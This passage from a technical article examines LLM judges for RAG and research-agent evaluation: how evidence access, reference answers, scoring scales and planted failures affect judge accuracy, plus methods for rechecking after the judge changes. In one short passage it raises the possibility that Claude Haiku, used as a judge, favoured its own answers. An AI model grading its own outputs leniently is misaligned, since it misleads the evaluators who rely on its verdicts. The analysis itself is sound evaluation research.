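The ranking of judges also depended on the scoring scale. When Verma and colleagues reduced the three-point scores to pass or fail, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.03 with the old one. Developers of a QA benchmark that grades answers as correct or incorrect therefore can't rely on a ranking of judges from a three-point scale.

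### Giving the judge the source, a reference answer or both

Leaving out the evidence lowers a judge's performance on faithfulness by far more than a few points. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which someone asked a RAG system how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that the retrieved passages gave no figure, although one of them gave $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts, but it caught the error when it was also given the passages.

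That example comes from RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers in which people marked the errors. The researchers had three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, quote the errors in 300 of these answers. F1 here measures the overlap between the quoted and marked text. They also had the judges classify 1,100 claims as supported or unsupported. These claims came from LLM-AggreFact, a set of 11 fact-checking datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

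| Range across the three judges | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, F1 | 0.185–0.217 | 0.336–0.476 |
| LLM-AggreFact, balanced accuracy | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |

The worst judge with the source beat the best one without it on both datasets, although Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini Flash. Youden's J (2 × balanced accuracy − 1) was at most 0.17 without the source and at least 0.55 with it. At a J of 0.17, correcting for the judge's error rates would multiply the sampling error by about six.

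A judge needs to see the right source. In another experiment on RAGTruth, the judge made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer without a source, 7.5 with the right source and 20.9 with a source from another question. Adding as many as ten irrelevant documents to the right source did much less harm, reducing the share of errors found by two to five percentage points.

The judge also found almost as many errors when it saw only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source text (90.8% of errors, compared with 92.7% from the full text). False complaints rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. This supports shortening evidence by relevance, but not LiveRAG's method of shortening it by position, which gave the judge only the first ten passages.

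Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a reference answer can replace the source. HaluEval QA's questions each have one correct answer, while FRANK's news articles can each have many acceptable summaries. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's balanced accuracy.

| What the judge had besides the answer | HaluEval QA | FRANK |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Source | 0.852 | 0.769 |
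| Reference | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Both | 0.903 | 0.618 |

On single-answer questions, the judge did better with the reference than with the source, partly because a correct answer usually repeats the reference. On summaries, a reference alone was useless, and adding one to the source made the judge worse, raising the share of correct sentences it rejected from 31% to 70%. A reference summary leaves out many true details from the article, and the judge apparently treated those details as unsupported.

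Long RAG answers resemble the summaries in this respect. A developer with one reference answer per question should be wary of adding it to a faithfulness prompt that already contains the passages. Splitting the reference answer into nuggets and grading coverage against them avoids the problem.

The FRANK result comes from a single judge, and a second language model matched the errors it reported to the labelled sentences. The choice of matching rule can change the conclusion. In a larger RAGTruth run, access to the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91% under a generous rule but lowered it from 95% to 92% under a strict one. The F1 and LLM-AggreFact results don't depend on this matching. Kumar and colleagues also report that only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met thresholds set in advance, so their measurements are more convincing than the theory behind them.

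### Planted failures in research agents' work

Research agents search the web over many steps and then write a report with citations, so judging them combines agent evaluation with RAG evaluation. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges with a version of the minimal-edit method. A language model inserted one failure into a recorded run or report, and two people confirmed that the altered version contained it and the original did not.

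The 472 pairs include 140 failures in reasoning, 132 in tool use and 200 in the final report. Each judge scored the two versions separately, and a failure counted as detected only if the judge gave the original a higher score.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
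| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |

Ties count as misses in these figures, so a rate below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. A judge that gave every version a 4, for example, would score 0%. Some misses may also be reasonable, since one bad citation in a long report needn't change its score on a five-point scale.

The differences between columns are more useful. GPT-OSS-120B had the best result on reasoning, but its rate on tool use was only half the best judge's. A developer who chose it for its reasoning scores and then used it to check tool calls would have passed over six judges that did better on tool use.

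The judges often missed errors in how agents handled evidence. When an agent's reasoning ignored or invented evidence, the best judge caught 38.0% of cases. When an agent cited the wrong source or stated something that no source contained, the best judge caught 51.9%. GPT-5.4 caught 90.9% of wrong tool choices, but there were only 11 such cases, of which it caught ten.

Judges did better when they scored only the altered step or passage. GPT-5.4's detection rate for reasoning failures rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate for report failures rose from 32.5% to 56.9%. The advantage is smaller in real evaluation, because nobody knows in advance where the error is and the judge can raise false alarms on every other passage. Failures that depend on the whole text, such as drifting off topic, were easier to detect when the judge saw the full text.

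Scoring several axes instead of giving one overall grade also helped with reports. For single passages, it raised Gemini's detection rate from 23.2% to 56.9%. Some of this gain may come from fewer ties, since an average of several scores can take more values than a single grade.

The planted failures resemble ones the researchers saw in real runs, but a language model wrote them, and natural errors may be easier or harder to notice. A RAG developer can reuse the method more easily than the percentages. For example, the developer could plant a wrong citation in 50 of the benchmark's own answers to estimate directly how often a judge misses one.

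### A difference between two models that depended on the judge

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* includes a small test of how changing the judge can affect a comparison. Each question in the test has three parts, and the supplied material covers only some of them. A good response answers the covered parts from the material and makes no claim about the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each answered 30 such cases five times, which gave 450 judged parts per model.

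| Judge | Haiku, parts handled correctly | Llama, parts handled correctly | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 44% | +10 points (+1 to +19) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30% | 32% | −2 points (−11 to +8) |

Both judges graded the same responses. With Haiku as the judge, Haiku's responses looked better than Llama's, but with Sonnet as the judge the difference disappeared. Sonnet found many more unsupported additions to otherwise correct answers. It found them in 56% of the covered parts of Haiku's responses, compared with 25% when Haiku was the judge, and in 41% of those in Llama's, compared with 26%.

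That could mean that Haiku favoured its own answers, or that its answers contained more of the subtle additions that a lenient judge misses. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The evidence for the original difference was also weak, because its interval almost included zero.

The author hand-labelled 30 parts from runs where the models were explicitly told to use only the material. The labels matched Haiku's verdicts on 20 parts and Sonnet's on 22, so they don't settle which judge was right. Most disagreements concerned claims slightly stronger than the material supports, such as "the score needed is 6.5" when the material says that most programmes require 6.5.

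Agreement also fell after the rubric gained a separate verdict for added claims, from 28 of 30 parts to 18 of 30 on a new sample. One person wrote the rubric and all the labels, and both judges are Claude models, so the pilot is best read as a warning about close comparisons.

### The minimum recheck after a change

When only the judge changes and its verdicts are yes/no, people can learn whether the new judge is more accurate by labeling only the answers on which it disagrees with the old one. Where the judges agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those answers don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 80 of 1,000 answers, and people find the new judge right on 50 and the old one right on 30. The new judge is right on 20 more answers, which makes its accuracy two percentage points higher.

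This gives the change in accuracy but not the accuracy itself, which still requires a random labelled sample. Counting the 80 disagreements separately for each system also shows whether the change helps one system more than another.

The same method works for the same judge with a reference added to its prompt or some passages removed. A small test with passages from a different question is also worth running, because a faithfulness judge should reject most answers when given unrelated passages. If its verdicts hardly change, it isn't using the evidence, and better passages won't help.

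| What changes | Which human labels still apply | Minimum recheck |
|---|---|---|
| The judge or its version | All of them | Label the answers on which the old and new verdicts differ, and count them by system |
| The evidence in the judge's prompt | All, if the system's answers and passages are the same | As above, plus about 50 answers with mismatched evidence |
| The rubric or scale | Only those for which the rule is the same | Relabel a sample under the new rule without showing annotators the judge's verdicts |
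| The retrieved passages behind existing answers | Correctness, but not faithfulness | Relabel faithfulness |
| The task, language or form of answer | None for the new answers | Label a new random sample and measure error rates on each axis for at least two judges |

The case in the last row requires the most resources, and there is no reliable shortcut. Neither Jury-on-Demand's learned selection of judges nor the voice-agent correction factors carried over reliably to new data.
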